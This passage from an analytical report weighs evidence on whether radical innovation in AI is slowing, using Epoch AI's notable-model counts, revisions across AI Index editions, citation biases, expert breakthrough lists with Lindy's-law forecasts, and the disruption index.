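The 2026 edition uses the database as it stood on 12 February 2026. Two of its charts, one on access to the models and one on access to their training code, show the same yearly totals from 2014 to 2025. The table lists these totals beside Malik's count of all models in the database, notable or not, from a copy of about the same date.

| Year | Notable models | All models in the database | Notable share |
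|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 33 | 35 | 94% |
| 2015 | 29 | 36 | 81% |
| 2016 | 49 | 83 | 59% |
| 2017 | 55 | 79 | 70% |
| 2018 | 37 | 87 | 43% |
| 2019 | 68 | 145 | 47% |
| 2020 | 50 | 112 | 45% |
| 2021 | 78 | 198 | 39% |
| 2022 | 91 | 217 | 42% |
| 2023 | 119 | 520 | 23% |
| 2024 | 98 | 946 | 10% |
| 2025 | 95 | 538 | 18% |

At face value, the number of notable models peaked in 2023 and was 20% lower in 2025. Almost all of that fall came in 2024, and the 2025 count was only three models below the 2024 count. The count also fell in 2015, 2018 and 2020, but each time it reached a new high the following year. It did not do so after 2023, although some recent models may not have had time to qualify.

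The number of notable models has risen over the longer term, from an average of 37 a year in 2014–2016 to 53 in 2017–2019, 73 in 2020–2022 and 104 in 2023–2025. The latest average is the highest on record, even though it includes the recent decline. If notable models were a good proxy for breakthroughs, the yearly version of the claim would be false for the period as a whole and arguable only since 2023.

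Yearly counts of notable models are a poor proxy for radical innovation. The counts total 802 models over 12 years, but Morris's list of recent breakthroughs has only three from the same period: the transformer, human feedback and reasoning models. The yearly count could double or halve without any change in the number of breakthroughs.

The last column of the table shows the notable share falling from 94% to 18%, but this mostly reflects how Epoch AI collects its data, so it is not strong support for the share version of the claim. The database has only two models from 2014 that were not notable, and researchers certainly trained more than that. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that the full dataset includes models that staff came across while studying other subjects, such as algorithmic progress and AI for biology. Biology alone accounts for 375 of the models in Malik's copy.

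Published papers are a better measure of the field's total output, though still a crude one. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI publications in computer science grew by a factor of 2.4 between 2013 and 2023, from about 102,000 to 242,000. Notable models grew by a factor of 3.6 between 2014 and 2023, so they became more common relative to papers, which is the opposite of what the share version predicts. Since then, publications have continued to grow while notable models have declined, so the ratio of models to papers has fallen. Testing the per-researcher version would require a count of AI researchers, which the database does not contain.

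### Who makes them

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities produced one. Five came from collaborations between the two, and two from other organisations. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. A total as high as OpenAI's probably reflects how often a large company releases models rather than 19 radical innovations in a year.

The decline since 2023 seems to have occurred entirely outside companies. The 2025 edition of the AI Index put industry's share of notable models at 60% in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024. If the 60% still holds for the revised 2023 total of 119, companies made about 71 notable models that year and everyone else made about 48. In 2025, companies made 87 and everyone else made eight. The calculation mixes two editions, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but only a very large revision would reverse the pattern.

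Universities may be producing fewer important ideas, but they may also no longer produce the kind of model that qualifies as notable. Few can spend millions of dollars on a training run or run a service with a million users, and record scores increasingly require large amounts of compute. Universities still produce many highly cited papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2023, Stanford HAI found that 42 came from academia and seven from industry, with most of the rest from collaborations. A university paper can therefore introduce a widely influential method without adding to the count of notable models.

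### Highly cited and historically significant models

A better series for this question would count only models tagged "highly cited" or "historical significance", leaving out those that qualify only through cost, use or a record score. There appears to be no published yearly count of these models. The AI Index breaks notable models down by country, sector, organisation and access, but not by the criterion they met, and Malik's yearly figures cover all models together.

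Epoch AI's *Downloads* offers the notable models as a public spreadsheet file, updated as recently as November 2026, with a field for every criterion a model meets. Anyone counting the models should include each one only once, since many carry both tags, and should give the date of the file. They should also check whether models with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations still have the "highly cited" tag, which would show whether Epoch AI applied its new threshold to old entries. The file's citation figures could then be used to apply the same threshold to every year, though only 40% of models in the full database have a citation figure.

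The peak in 2023 is a finding about notable models only, and nobody has yet published a count limited to influential ones. If expensive and popular commercial models caused most of the growth up to 2023, the number of influential models may have been level or falling throughout. It could also have risen along with the total.

Even the narrower series would include many models that are not paradigm-level. Llama 2, for example, has both tags. "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", the 2015 DeepMind paper on a system that learned to play Atari games, also has more than 5,000 citations, but it much more plausibly introduced an approach, because many later game-playing systems built on the way it combined deep networks with reinforcement learning. A count by tag would weight the two models equally, so somebody would still have to judge each model individually to separate them.

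## What a count of landmark models can and cannot show

If a yearly count of the highly cited and historically significant models in Epoch AI's data fell after 2020, a shortage of new ideas would be one explanation. But several errors in the count could also produce a fall, or hide one, regardless of how many new ideas there were.

### Recent models have had less time

A model released last month cannot yet have 5,000 citations or a page in a textbook, so a count of influential models will omit it even if it turns out to be the most important of the decade. Undercounting recent items because they have not had time to qualify is called right-censoring. It lowers the counts for the latest years, which makes breakthroughs in any field appear to be getting rarer.

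The AI Index allows a partial test because each edition uses a new copy of Epoch AI's database. The sector figures in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) add up to 89 notable models for 2023. The next two editions give 105 and 119 for the same year. The table shows the three editions' totals for recent years, with a dash where an edition gives none.

| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
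|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | – | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | – | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | – | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | – | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 |

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, which uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 17 March 2025, shows a 42% fall in the number of landmark models between 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI found the exact cause difficult to pinpoint, but suggested larger training runs, more complex technology and the "heightened challenge of developing new modeling approaches". That last suggestion is close to the claim that radical innovation is slowing. Eleven months later, Epoch AI's totals were higher by 37 models for 2024 and 14 for 2023, which reduced the fall to 18%.

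Comparing years at the same stage of revision is fairer. The first published count was 89 for 2023, 61 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, so 2025 had the highest first count, although the latest edition ranks it last of the three. The second count was 105 for 2023 and 98 for 2024, a fall of 7%. If the 2025 count grows in the next edition by the same percentage as the 2023 count did, it will reach 112. If it grows by the same percentage as the 2024 count did, it will reach 153, which would be a record. The larger revision may have been a one-off. In July 2025, Epoch AI widened its documentation from notable models to every model it records, which may have turned up notable models that staff had missed.

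Some revisions lowered the counts. The total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, and late additions cannot explain a loss, so staff must have removed, redated or reclassified entries. The 2025 edition lists 186 notable Google models from 2014 to 2024. The next edition lists 191 up to 2025, but 12 of those are from 2025, which leaves 179 for the earlier period. The stricter citation threshold may explain the drop. Between the two editions, the total for 2014 to 2020 fell by 24 models and the total for 2021 to 2024 rose by 59, so the newer edition shows faster growth over the same years.

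These revisions are probably due mostly to the delay before Epoch AI's staff enter or classify a model. Recognition by other researchers takes longer. The first count for 2024 included no models developed by universities alone, and Stanford HAI warned against taking the zero literally, since papers that introduce significant architectures may need years to become prominent. Three annual editions cannot measure a delay of five or ten years. Delays in recognition would affect a count restricted to influential models more than the full count, because a model's cost and number of users become clear sooner than its influence.

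### More papers and longer reference lists

The growth of research has the opposite effect. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), a critique of another citation measure, describes how citations lose value as researchers publish more papers with longer reference lists. The number of citations across science grows by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. *Nature* has published roughly the same number of papers a year for 60 years, but its average reference list grew from 7 entries in 1970 to 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), a closely related paper, uses a broader collection of articles and finds an average of 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

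AI has grown faster than science as a whole. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers published in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. A model cited by 1% of each year's AI papers would gain about 1,000 citations a year at the 2013 volume and 2,600 at the 2024 volume. It would pass 5,000 citations in about five years at the lower rate and two at the higher, even though it would be equally important to the field in both cases.

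An old model can also collect citations from today's larger field, but interest in most papers fades with age, so models whose best years come when the field is large gain the most. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017) points out that citation inflation can mask this loss of interest. A fixed threshold therefore makes later years look too productive once their models have had time to be recognised, and the count could hide a real decline. Raising the threshold equally for every year, from 1,000 to 5,000, does not remove that bias.

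### Models without papers

Citations also depend on what companies publish. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, companies working alone produced 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only seven in 2023 and six in 2024. Over the same years, their share of notable models climbed above 90%. Stanford HAI notes that many industrial laboratories now publish less often or disclose less. This lowers the totals for recent years in any count that relies on citations, as does right-censoring. However, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited publications of 2023, although it left out the model's size and architecture.

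Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a model contains a radical idea. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four, according to Stanford HAI. If a company keeps a new training method secret and a university group publishes the same method a year later, the university gets the citations and the idea enters the count a year late. If nobody outside the company works out the method, the idea never enters the count. The company's model may still count as notable because of its cost or its users, but neither shows whether its design is new.

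### Thin records before 2010

Epoch AI's database has about four models a year from 1950 to 2009 and about 200 a year since, but this 50-fold increase doesn't measure how much more inventive the field became. Thin coverage of the early decades leads to an undercount of their models, which would hide a long-run slowdown in the number of landmarks per year. It would also exaggerate any decline in landmarks as a share of all models. The early entries are mostly models that later writers remembered, so an unusually large proportion of them are landmarks, and that proportion was bound to fall once staff began to record ordinary models.

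A list of landmarks should be less affected, since textbooks cover landmarks best. But the database includes only models that learn, so it leaves out most expert systems, the first of Dhar's four paradigms. A count that starts in the 1970s would include little from those years except precursors of today's methods.

### One idea, many models

Google's 191 notable models since 2014 include the transformer and BERT. Most of the others apply or refine an existing approach. If companies release new versions more often, the count rises without any increase in new ideas, so it can rise even while radical innovation slows.

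A count of landmark models leaves out ideas that do not come as a model. Epoch AI's documentation gives the example of "Scaling scaling laws with board games", which examines how scaling affects systems that play board games. The paper does not qualify because it has few citations, used small models and did not attempt a record score. Yet developers use scaling laws of this general kind to plan large training runs. It is plausible, though a guess, that new ideas increasingly take the form of training methods, as human feedback did, rather than new architectures. If so, the bias has grown, and a count of models will miss or misdate more of the recent ideas.

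### The advantage of coming first

The physicist Mark Newman concluded in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) that in some areas, the way to be well cited is to write the first paper rather than the best one. A likely reason is that researchers find papers to cite in other papers' reference lists, so well-known papers become better known.

*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) quantifies this advantage. In a simple version of the model, each new citation goes to a previously uncited paper with probability ρ, and otherwise repeats an earlier citation chosen at random. The first paper then gets about 1/ρ times as many citations as the pattern among later papers would predict. The test case was research on scale-free networks, in which a few points have most of the connections. The founding paper, by Albert-László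 Barabási and Réka Albert, had 9.78 times the citations predicted by the pattern among 692 later papers, which is close to what the model predicts if ρ is about 0.1.

Cao and Li (2026), in *Constructing BERT Models*, looked for the same advantage in AI. They started with 477,718 papers from a repository of machine-learning research and found 9,485 with the letters "BERT" in the abstract. They used a language model to help discard irrelevant matches, such as the mathematical term "Hilbert space", which left 4,208. They then used citation links to build a family tree of BERT-related models, in which BioBERT, for instance, descends from BERT. They gave each paper a generation score, which is the average position in the tree of the models named in its abstract. The score let them separate a model's place in the tree from its date, since people can publish papers about early types of model quite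 late.

Cao and Li divided the papers into ten equal groups by score. The groups had similar numbers of citations after one year, but after three years the earliest group had about 50% more than the latest. The pattern held when they adjusted for publication date, field, venue and team size, and when they excluded self-citations. Each extra point on the score, which runs from 0 to 14.88, was associated with about 3% fewer citations after one year, 7% fewer after two and 10% fewer after three. Their type of regression works in logarithms, so its coefficients should be read as percentages, although Cao and Li read them as numbers of citations lost.

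The study is weak evidence about landmarks because it covers ordinary papers, far from a threshold of 5,000 citations. The average paper had 8.6 citations after three years. The highest count in the summary table is 25 for all three periods, which suggests a cut-off somewhere in the data. If there was one, the true gap could be larger than the one Cao and Li found.

It is also unclear how much of the early models' advantage is undeserved. Cao and Li expected later models to get fewer citations partly because they are more derivative, and their design cannot separate the effect of being first from that of being better. The first model in a family is more likely to be the radical one, so citations do help identify radical models. But a model with ten times as many citations is not necessarily ten times as innovative. Within one paradigm, citation counts tend to fall with time even if later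 ideas are just as good, which makes a slowdown look larger than it is. Newman found no such effect in some fields. In fields that do show it, a few later papers still attract far more attention than their date predicts, and Newman suggests looking for breakthroughs among them.

### Small numbers

An unbiased count would still have to deal with chance. Suppose it finds six landmarks in one ten-year period and three in the next, and suppose that the underlying rate never changed. Each of the nine landmarks was then equally likely to fall in either period, like nine tosses of a coin, which have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. The number of outcomes with three or fewer landmarks in the later period is

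1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130

where the terms are the numbers of ways to place none, one, two or three of the nine there. The probability is 130/512, or about 25%. A quarter of the time, a field with a perfectly steady rate would appear to have slowed by half or more.

A real halving would be just as hard to see. To keep the risk of a false alarm under 5%, a researcher with nine landmarks could announce a decline only if at most one of them fell in the later period. That happens by chance 10 times in 512, or 2% of the time, whereas allowing two would raise the risk to 9%. If the rate really had halved, each landmark would have a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period, and the probability of at most one doing so is

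(2/3)⁹ + 9 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁸ ≈ 14%

The test would therefore miss a true halving about six times out of seven. A two-to-one split doesn't pass the 5% test until there are 30 landmarks, divided 20 to 10. A researcher would need nearly 60 landmarks to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving. AI has seven landmarks that keep coming up, from the multi-layer perceptron to reasoning models, over more than half a century.

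A looser definition of a landmark model gives larger counts, but it includes models such as Llama 2 that introduced no new approach. Even the full count of notable models is noisy. If models appeared independently and at a constant rate, a fall at least as large as that from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025 would happen about 6% of the time. The real chance is higher because companies release models in batches, and because measuring from the peak means choosing the starting year that makes the fall look largest. Setting the boundaries between periods after seeing the dates creates the same problem.

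### Better designs

A fixed citation window deals with right-censoring. If the count includes only citations from each model's first three years, a model from 2015 gets no advantage from the eight years after that. But the series then stops three years before the present, so in October 2026 it could not include o1 or any later reasoning model. A one-year window would reach 2025, but one year was too short to separate early from late BERT models in Cao and Li's work.

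*The Memory of Science* (2016) recommends correcting for citation inflation with a deflator based on the number of papers published, much as economists adjust prices. By the AI publication figures, 1,000 citations in 2013 would be equivalent to about 2,500 in 2024. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* applied such an adjustment to physics articles published in 2000, using citations up to 2015. The average in each group of articles was still about twice the median, so a few papers still dominated. Newman's *Prediction of highly cited papers* (2013) ranked twenty papers by how many standard deviations each stood above the average of about 100 others published around the same time. The ranking leaves out most of Newman's own qualifying papers, which he omitted "out of modesty".

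Replacing the threshold with a top percentile also removes inflation, but it can determine the result in advance. If the landmarks are the 100 most-cited papers of each year, there will be 100 every year. If they are the top 1%, their share of the field will always be 1%, and their number will rise whenever researchers publish more. A percentile is useful for drawing up a shortlist. Experts could then judge, preferably without seeing dates or citation counts, which papers on it introduced a new approach, and the number of those could rise or fall.

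An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three models appear at the start of 2014, and the field publishes 300,000 papers over the next three years. Three more appear at the start of 2022, and the field publishes 750,000 papers over the next three years. Someone counts the landmarks at the end of 2024.

| Model | Released | Citations in first three years | Divided by the field's papers in those years | All citations by the end of 2024 |
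|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2014 | 4,200 | 1.4% | 12,000 |
| B | 2014 | 3,600 | 1.2% | 4,700 |
| C | 2014 | 3,300 | 1.1% | 4,100 |
| D | 2022 | 9,000 | 1.2% | 9,000 |
| E | 2022 | 6,750 | 0.9% | 6,750 |
| F | 2022 | 6,000 | 0.8% | 6,000 |

With a threshold of 5,000 total citations, 2014 has one landmark (A) and 2022 has three, so breakthroughs seem to have tripled. If a landmark instead needs three-year citations equal to at least 1% of the field's papers, the corrected count falls by two-thirds, from three in 2014 to one (D) in 2022.

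The corrected series also has a bias, because adjusting for the field's size risks exaggerating a decline. More papers cited F than cited A, B or C in their first three years, and F fails only because the field had grown. As a field splits into specialities, it becomes harder for any model to matter to 1% of all researchers, even if every speciality has breakthroughs. BERT models show some sign of such splitting, since Cao and Li found that papers on later generations covered fewer topics. Since leaving out the adjustment risks hiding a decline, a careful researcher would report both series.

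Researchers could choose the definition of a landmark, the citation window, the periods and the adjustments to get a favourable result. The best protection is to fix all four before looking at the counts. Keeping a dated copy of the database each year would also let researchers compare models from different years at the same age, which a single copy does not allow.

### Which version a count can test

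A count with a fixed window could test whether breakthroughs per year are falling, at least for models released up to about 2023. But a count of fewer than ten landmarks could detect little except a very large drop.

The claim that innovation per researcher has declined may be easier to test, given figures for the number of researchers. In the earlier example, six landmarks were followed by three. If the second period had 2.5 times as many researchers as the first, and output per researcher had stayed the same, each landmark would have had a 2.5/3.5, or 71%, chance of falling in the second period. The probability that three or fewer of the nine would do so is about 2%. The same nine landmarks, which show almost nothing about the yearly rate, can therefore be fairly strong evidence that output per researcher fell, provided that enough time has passed for landmarks from the second period to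 be recognised.

A count of landmark models cannot test the share version, which also requires a count of every other innovation in the field, including the small ones. Nobody keeps such a count. The number of papers is only a rough substitute, since researchers can split the same work into more papers.

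## Lists of breakthroughs and the time between them

An expert who draws up a list of breakthroughs can include methods and theories, which Epoch AI's database omits unless they came with a trained model. Each entry has a date, so anyone can check whether the gaps between breakthroughs are getting longer. But the result depends on what the expert thinks was important.

### Innovations per head

The best-known study of this kind, Huebner's *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), covers all of science and technology. Huebner took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book by Bunch and Hellemans, divided the number in each year by the world's population, and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people, and falls to about six by 2000.

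In Huebner's study, the rate of innovation per person fell during the twentieth century, but world population nearly quadrupled, so the yearly total rose for most of the century. Multiplying the fitted curve by world population gives about 26 events in 1900, 41 in 1980 and 36 in 2000. The total dipped only near the end of the century, the period in which historians have had the least time to recognise what mattered. Huebner accepts that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, and adds that dividing by anything that grew faster than population would give a steeper fall. The number of researchers almost certainly grew faster, so the decline per researcher would be steeper.

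Later writers have left out this distinction. *The Innovation Paradox* (Sarica and Luo, 2024) cites Huebner for a decline in breakthrough inventions over time but doesn't mention population. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (2014) cites a fall in the number of patents since 1850–1900 as an example of Huebner's decline. But Huebner also measured patents per head, dividing the patents issued to American residents by the American population, and this rate peaked in 1916.

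Huebner claims that by 2004 humanity had developed 85% of the technology that will ever be economically feasible. The figure comes from projecting the bell curve forward and calculating what share of its total innovations had already happened. But a bell curve of this kind always has a finite total, so fitting one to any data would produce a limit. Huebner compared it only with a world in which innovation per head grows exponentially. If the world made the same number of innovations every year forever while its population kept growing, the rate per head would fall even though there was no limit. Huebner also suggests that the limit may be in the human brain rather than in technology, in which case inventions such as artificial intelligence could raise the rate again.

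### The replies

John Smart, the president of a think tank that studies accelerating change, repeated the patent calculation with newer data. Patents per person had fallen by half between the peak and 1985. In Huebner's data they were back to 75% of the peak by 1999, and Smart found that they had since reached 95% (Bailey 2005, *Creative Accounting*). This recovery makes the series poor evidence of a permanent decline.

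Smart also argued that recent innovation is harder to see. A historian may list the car as one innovation, although a Toyota Prius contains very different technology from a Model T. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports Huebner's answer that an advance too obscure for historians of technology to notice is "probably a minor event". For radical innovation, Huebner has the stronger argument, since most of the changes inside the car left its basic idea in place. But historians can also be late to recognize a breakthrough. Few people outside machine translation would have listed attention as one before 2017.

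*A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a forum thread started by stbalbach (2005), includes another suggestion from Smart's review, that people may lose interest in developing technology further as they grow richer and it meets more of their needs. This would reduce the number of innovations even if plenty of ideas remained, but it doesn't seem to fit AI well, since spending there is still growing fast.

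The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list of events as arbitrary, but a different list agrees closely with it on when innovation was high and low. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* describes work by Woodley, who compared Huebner's numbers with those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. However, Murray's survey stops in 1950, so it can't confirm the later part of the decline, and two historians may share the same blind spots.

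Eric Drexler, who developed some of the main ideas behind nanotechnology, proposed tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. That would avoid subjective lists, but it would measure capability rather than new ideas.

The physicist Theodore Modis agreed with Huebner that growth can't stay exponential but expected a much gentler decline. Adler quotes him as saying the world is at the peak of its rate of change, with as much change ahead as behind. The abstract of Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, describes the issue as a fall in the percentage of the world's people who produce innovations. That percentage could fall simply because population grew fastest in poor countries, where few people had the means to invent. Huebner recognised this problem and used American patents partly to avoid it.

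A decline may also be one phase of a longer cycle. In a study of technology over many thousands of years, Grinin and others find that periods rich in basic breakthroughs alternate with other phases. This pattern resembles Anderson and Tushman's cycle on a far larger scale, so even a list covering a century or two could end in a quiet period.

### Guessing how much is left

Huebner used a curve to calculate the fraction of technology already discovered. The Median Group, a small research organisation, instead asked people to guess the fraction for AI and converted the guess into a date.

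The group published its first model in 2018 and later revised it. Its researchers listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each one. To separate new ideas from the effect of bigger computers, they defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. The user enters a guess at the percentage of all AI insights that researchers have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

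A simplified version shows how strongly the date depends on the guess. Suppose researchers have found insights at a steady rate for *T* years and now have a fraction *f* of the total. The remaining fraction is 1 − *f*, so the remaining time is

T × (1 − f)/f

With *T* = 70, which takes the field back to the 1950s, the results are:

| Guess at the fraction found | Years until the last insight |
|---|---|
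| 95% | 4 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 75% | 23 |
| 50% | 70 |
| 25% | 210 |
| 10% | 630 |

Moving the guess from 90% to 95% halves the wait, and moving it from 90% to 50% makes the wait nine times as long. Nobody has a good way to choose between these numbers, because they depend on how many ideas remain undiscovered. The model takes its pace from the history of past insights, but the length of the wait depends mostly on the guess.

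The assumption of a steady rate matters nearly as much. If researchers find the easiest insights first, the last few will take longest. Suppose the yearly rate of discovery is proportional to the number of insights still undiscovered, and researchers took 70 years to find 90% of the total. They would then need another 70 years to get from 90% to 99%, because they find nine-tenths of what is left in each 70-year period. At a steady rate, the same step would take seven years.

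A dated list could help tell these two cases apart. In the second case, insights would now be arriving at a tenth of their original rate, and a slowdown that large should be visible unless growth in the number of researchers has hidden it. The dates used in the Median Group's approach could therefore provide evidence on the yearly version of the claim. The group's forecast does not, because it assumes that the stock of insights is finite and estimates when it will run out.

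### Alexander's list and Lindy's law

In 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten published a forecast that doesn't require guessing the total. He was answering people who think AGI must be far away because it requires a new paradigm. His list covers only discoveries that led to modern language models. The gaps in the last column are calculated from his dates, with the 1950s taken as 1955.

| Date | Discovery | Years since the one before |
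|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | – |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | about 12 |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | 43 |
| 2017 | Transformer and LLMs | 7 |
| 2022 | Human feedback and chatbots | 5 |
| 2024 | Step-by-step reasoning, with more computing time per answer | 2 |

To estimate the next gap, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here the thing that lasts is the wait for a new paradigm. If *a* is the number of years since the last advance of a given size, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

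P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

If the last advance of a given size came *a* years ago, the chance of still waiting for the next one after *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This chance is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait is *a* years. It is three-quarters when *t* = *a*/3, which is the 25th percentile. The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Deep learning was sixteen years old by his dating, so for an advance that large the median is sixteen years and the 25th percentile is about five.

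The rule follows from the simplified insight model if we replace the guess with complete ignorance. Let *f* now be the fraction of the wait between two breakthroughs that has already passed, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If *a* is the time since the last breakthrough, the remaining wait is a(1 − f)/f. This exceeds *t* when *f* is below a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). Someone who knew only the date of the last breakthrough would therefore get Alexander's numbers.

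So the forecast depends on how large an advance AGI would need. Alexander gives the medians and 25th percentiles for the transformer and deep learning, and the other figures come from the same formula.

| Last advance of the required size | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
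| Deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander's main point, drawn from the first column, is that even someone who thinks AGI needs another transformer or another deep learning should give it a 25% chance of arriving in three to five years, which is too soon to ignore. The calculation for the transformer is fairly robust to a change of rule. If breakthroughs instead arrived at random with a constant average of one every nine years, the 25th percentile would be 2.6 years and the median about six. The two rules differ mostly in the probability of long waits. Lindy's law gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years, compared with 5% for the constant rate.

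Neither calculation shows whether breakthroughs are slowing down. Lindy's law is based only on the current gap and leaves out all earlier ones, including the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. It also assumes a slowdown, because under it a breakthrough becomes less likely in any given year the longer people have waited. The chance of one in the next year is 10% after nine years of waiting and about 5% after eighteen.

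### More researchers, steady gaps

Alexander considers the objection that the easiest paradigms came first, so the next one will be harder to find. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown at a rate he calls unprecedented for a science, and AI systems may soon add to it. He therefore expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law predicts and treats the law's estimate as an upper bound.

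If this reply is right, radical innovation in AI has slowed per researcher but not per year. Moore's law also held up because research effort kept rising.

There is no general reason for the two effects to cancel exactly. In the earlier equation linking researchers to breakthroughs, the gaps between breakthroughs shrink in the long run if the workforce grows by a steady percentage, and lengthen once it stops growing. Constant gaps would require growth between these two cases, and Alexander gives no data on how often that has happened in other fields.

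His argument about scaling is also hard to reconcile with Lindy's law. He believes past paradigms mattered because they let developers keep turning more computing power into better results after an older approach had stopped doing so. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies try existing proposals, followed by progress at the old rate. The date of the next paradigm would then depend mainly on when language models stall, and very little on how many years have passed since the transformer.

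He adds that a new paradigm should become useful faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. He may be right about capability. Being able to test a breakthrough quickly at full scale would also affect future lists, because it would be recognized sooner than earlier ones were.

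### Reading the gaps

At face value, Alexander's list contradicts the claim that breakthroughs per year are falling. Since 1967 the gaps between breakthroughs have shrunk each time, from 43 years to 7, 5 and then 2. Four gaps can come in 24 orders, so if there were no underlying trend, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing them in decreasing order.

That calculation assumes that Alexander applied the same standard to every period, which is doubtful. Advances may look larger when they are recent. Bunch and Hellemans's list has the same problem. It includes 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and Huebner thought that some people would call all but the first marginal improvements. A strict judge could leave out human feedback and reasoning models, since both kept the transformer. Alexander doesn't use either to set the standard for a new paradigm, because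 the sceptics he is answering want something at least as large as the transformer.

Without the last two entries, the gaps are about 12, 43 and 7 years, followed by nine years with nothing so far. The current wait is already longer than the gap before it. Splitting the recent past into two equal periods makes the effect clearer:

| Period | Alexander's full list | Without the last two entries |
|---|---|---|
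| 2009–2017 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018–2026 | 2 | 0 |

The full list now shows a steady rate and the shorter one shows breakthroughs stopping, but neither is strong evidence. By the earlier coin-toss reasoning, two breakthroughs equally likely to fall in either period would both fall in the first a quarter of the time.

The early part of the list is just as open to revision. The 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010 includes the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, and the LSTM of 1997. Adding both and still leaving out the last two entries gives gaps of about 12, 19, 11, 13 and 7 years, followed by the nine years since the transformer. That looks like roughly one breakthrough a decade, with no clear trend.

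Alexander's choice of subject adds another bias, because he lists only the ancestors of today's language models. Someone writing in the 1980s would probably have put expert systems near the top, but Alexander omits them because language models don't descend from them. His list leaves out the dead ends of the early decades, but it can't yet leave out those of the 2020s, since nobody knows which current methods the next generation of systems will keep. A list of ancestors will therefore tend to be more crowded near the present, even if the true rate of breakthroughs never changes.

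Automatically discounting the latest entries would be a mistake, though. Someone who dropped the last two in 2019 would have removed deep learning and the transformer, and concluded that AI had produced nothing important since 1967. A paper from the past few years may also turn out to belong on the list.

Asking more experts would only partly help. Sarica and Luo point out that what seems original to one group of experts may not to another, and that experts have incomplete knowledge of earlier work. Comparing lists drawn up independently by several people would show how much the gaps between breakthroughs depend on who chooses them. To measure the bias towards recent work, a researcher would also need old lists. If half of the "recent breakthroughs" that experts named in 1990 or 2005 were missing from lists written ten years later, it would be reasonable to expect similar losses from the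 entries for 2022 and 2024.

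## Evidence from citations and wording

Researchers can apply a fixed rule to the citations between millions of papers, or to the words in their abstracts, instead of relying on one expert's list of breakthroughs. Because these methods cover small advances as well as large ones, they can address whether radical innovations make up a shrinking share of AI research, which a list of breakthroughs cannot. Neither method measures radical innovation directly, so the results depend on how well the rule identifies it.

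### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the best-known rule, the disruption index or CD index, for patents in 2017. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it and stop citing the works it drew on. If it only adds to earlier work, they should cite both. The index is

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, and *B* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references. *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The score runs from −1, when all of these later papers fall in *B*, to 1, when they all fall in *F*. Most studies count only citations from the first five years.

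Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, its references or both. Four cite only the paper, two cite both and four cite only the references, so the score is (4 − 2)/10 = 0.2. The table shows how this score changes if the database has lost the paper's reference list, or if one of the references is very famous.

| Case | *F* | *B* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 |
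| Reference list missing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One very famous reference | 4 | 2 | 994 | 0.002 |

The six authors who cite the paper make the same citations in all three cases. When the reference list is missing, nobody appears to cite the paper's predecessors, so the paper gets the highest possible score. When the list includes a famous reference, the large value of *R* pushes the score almost to zero.

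### A decline and its critics

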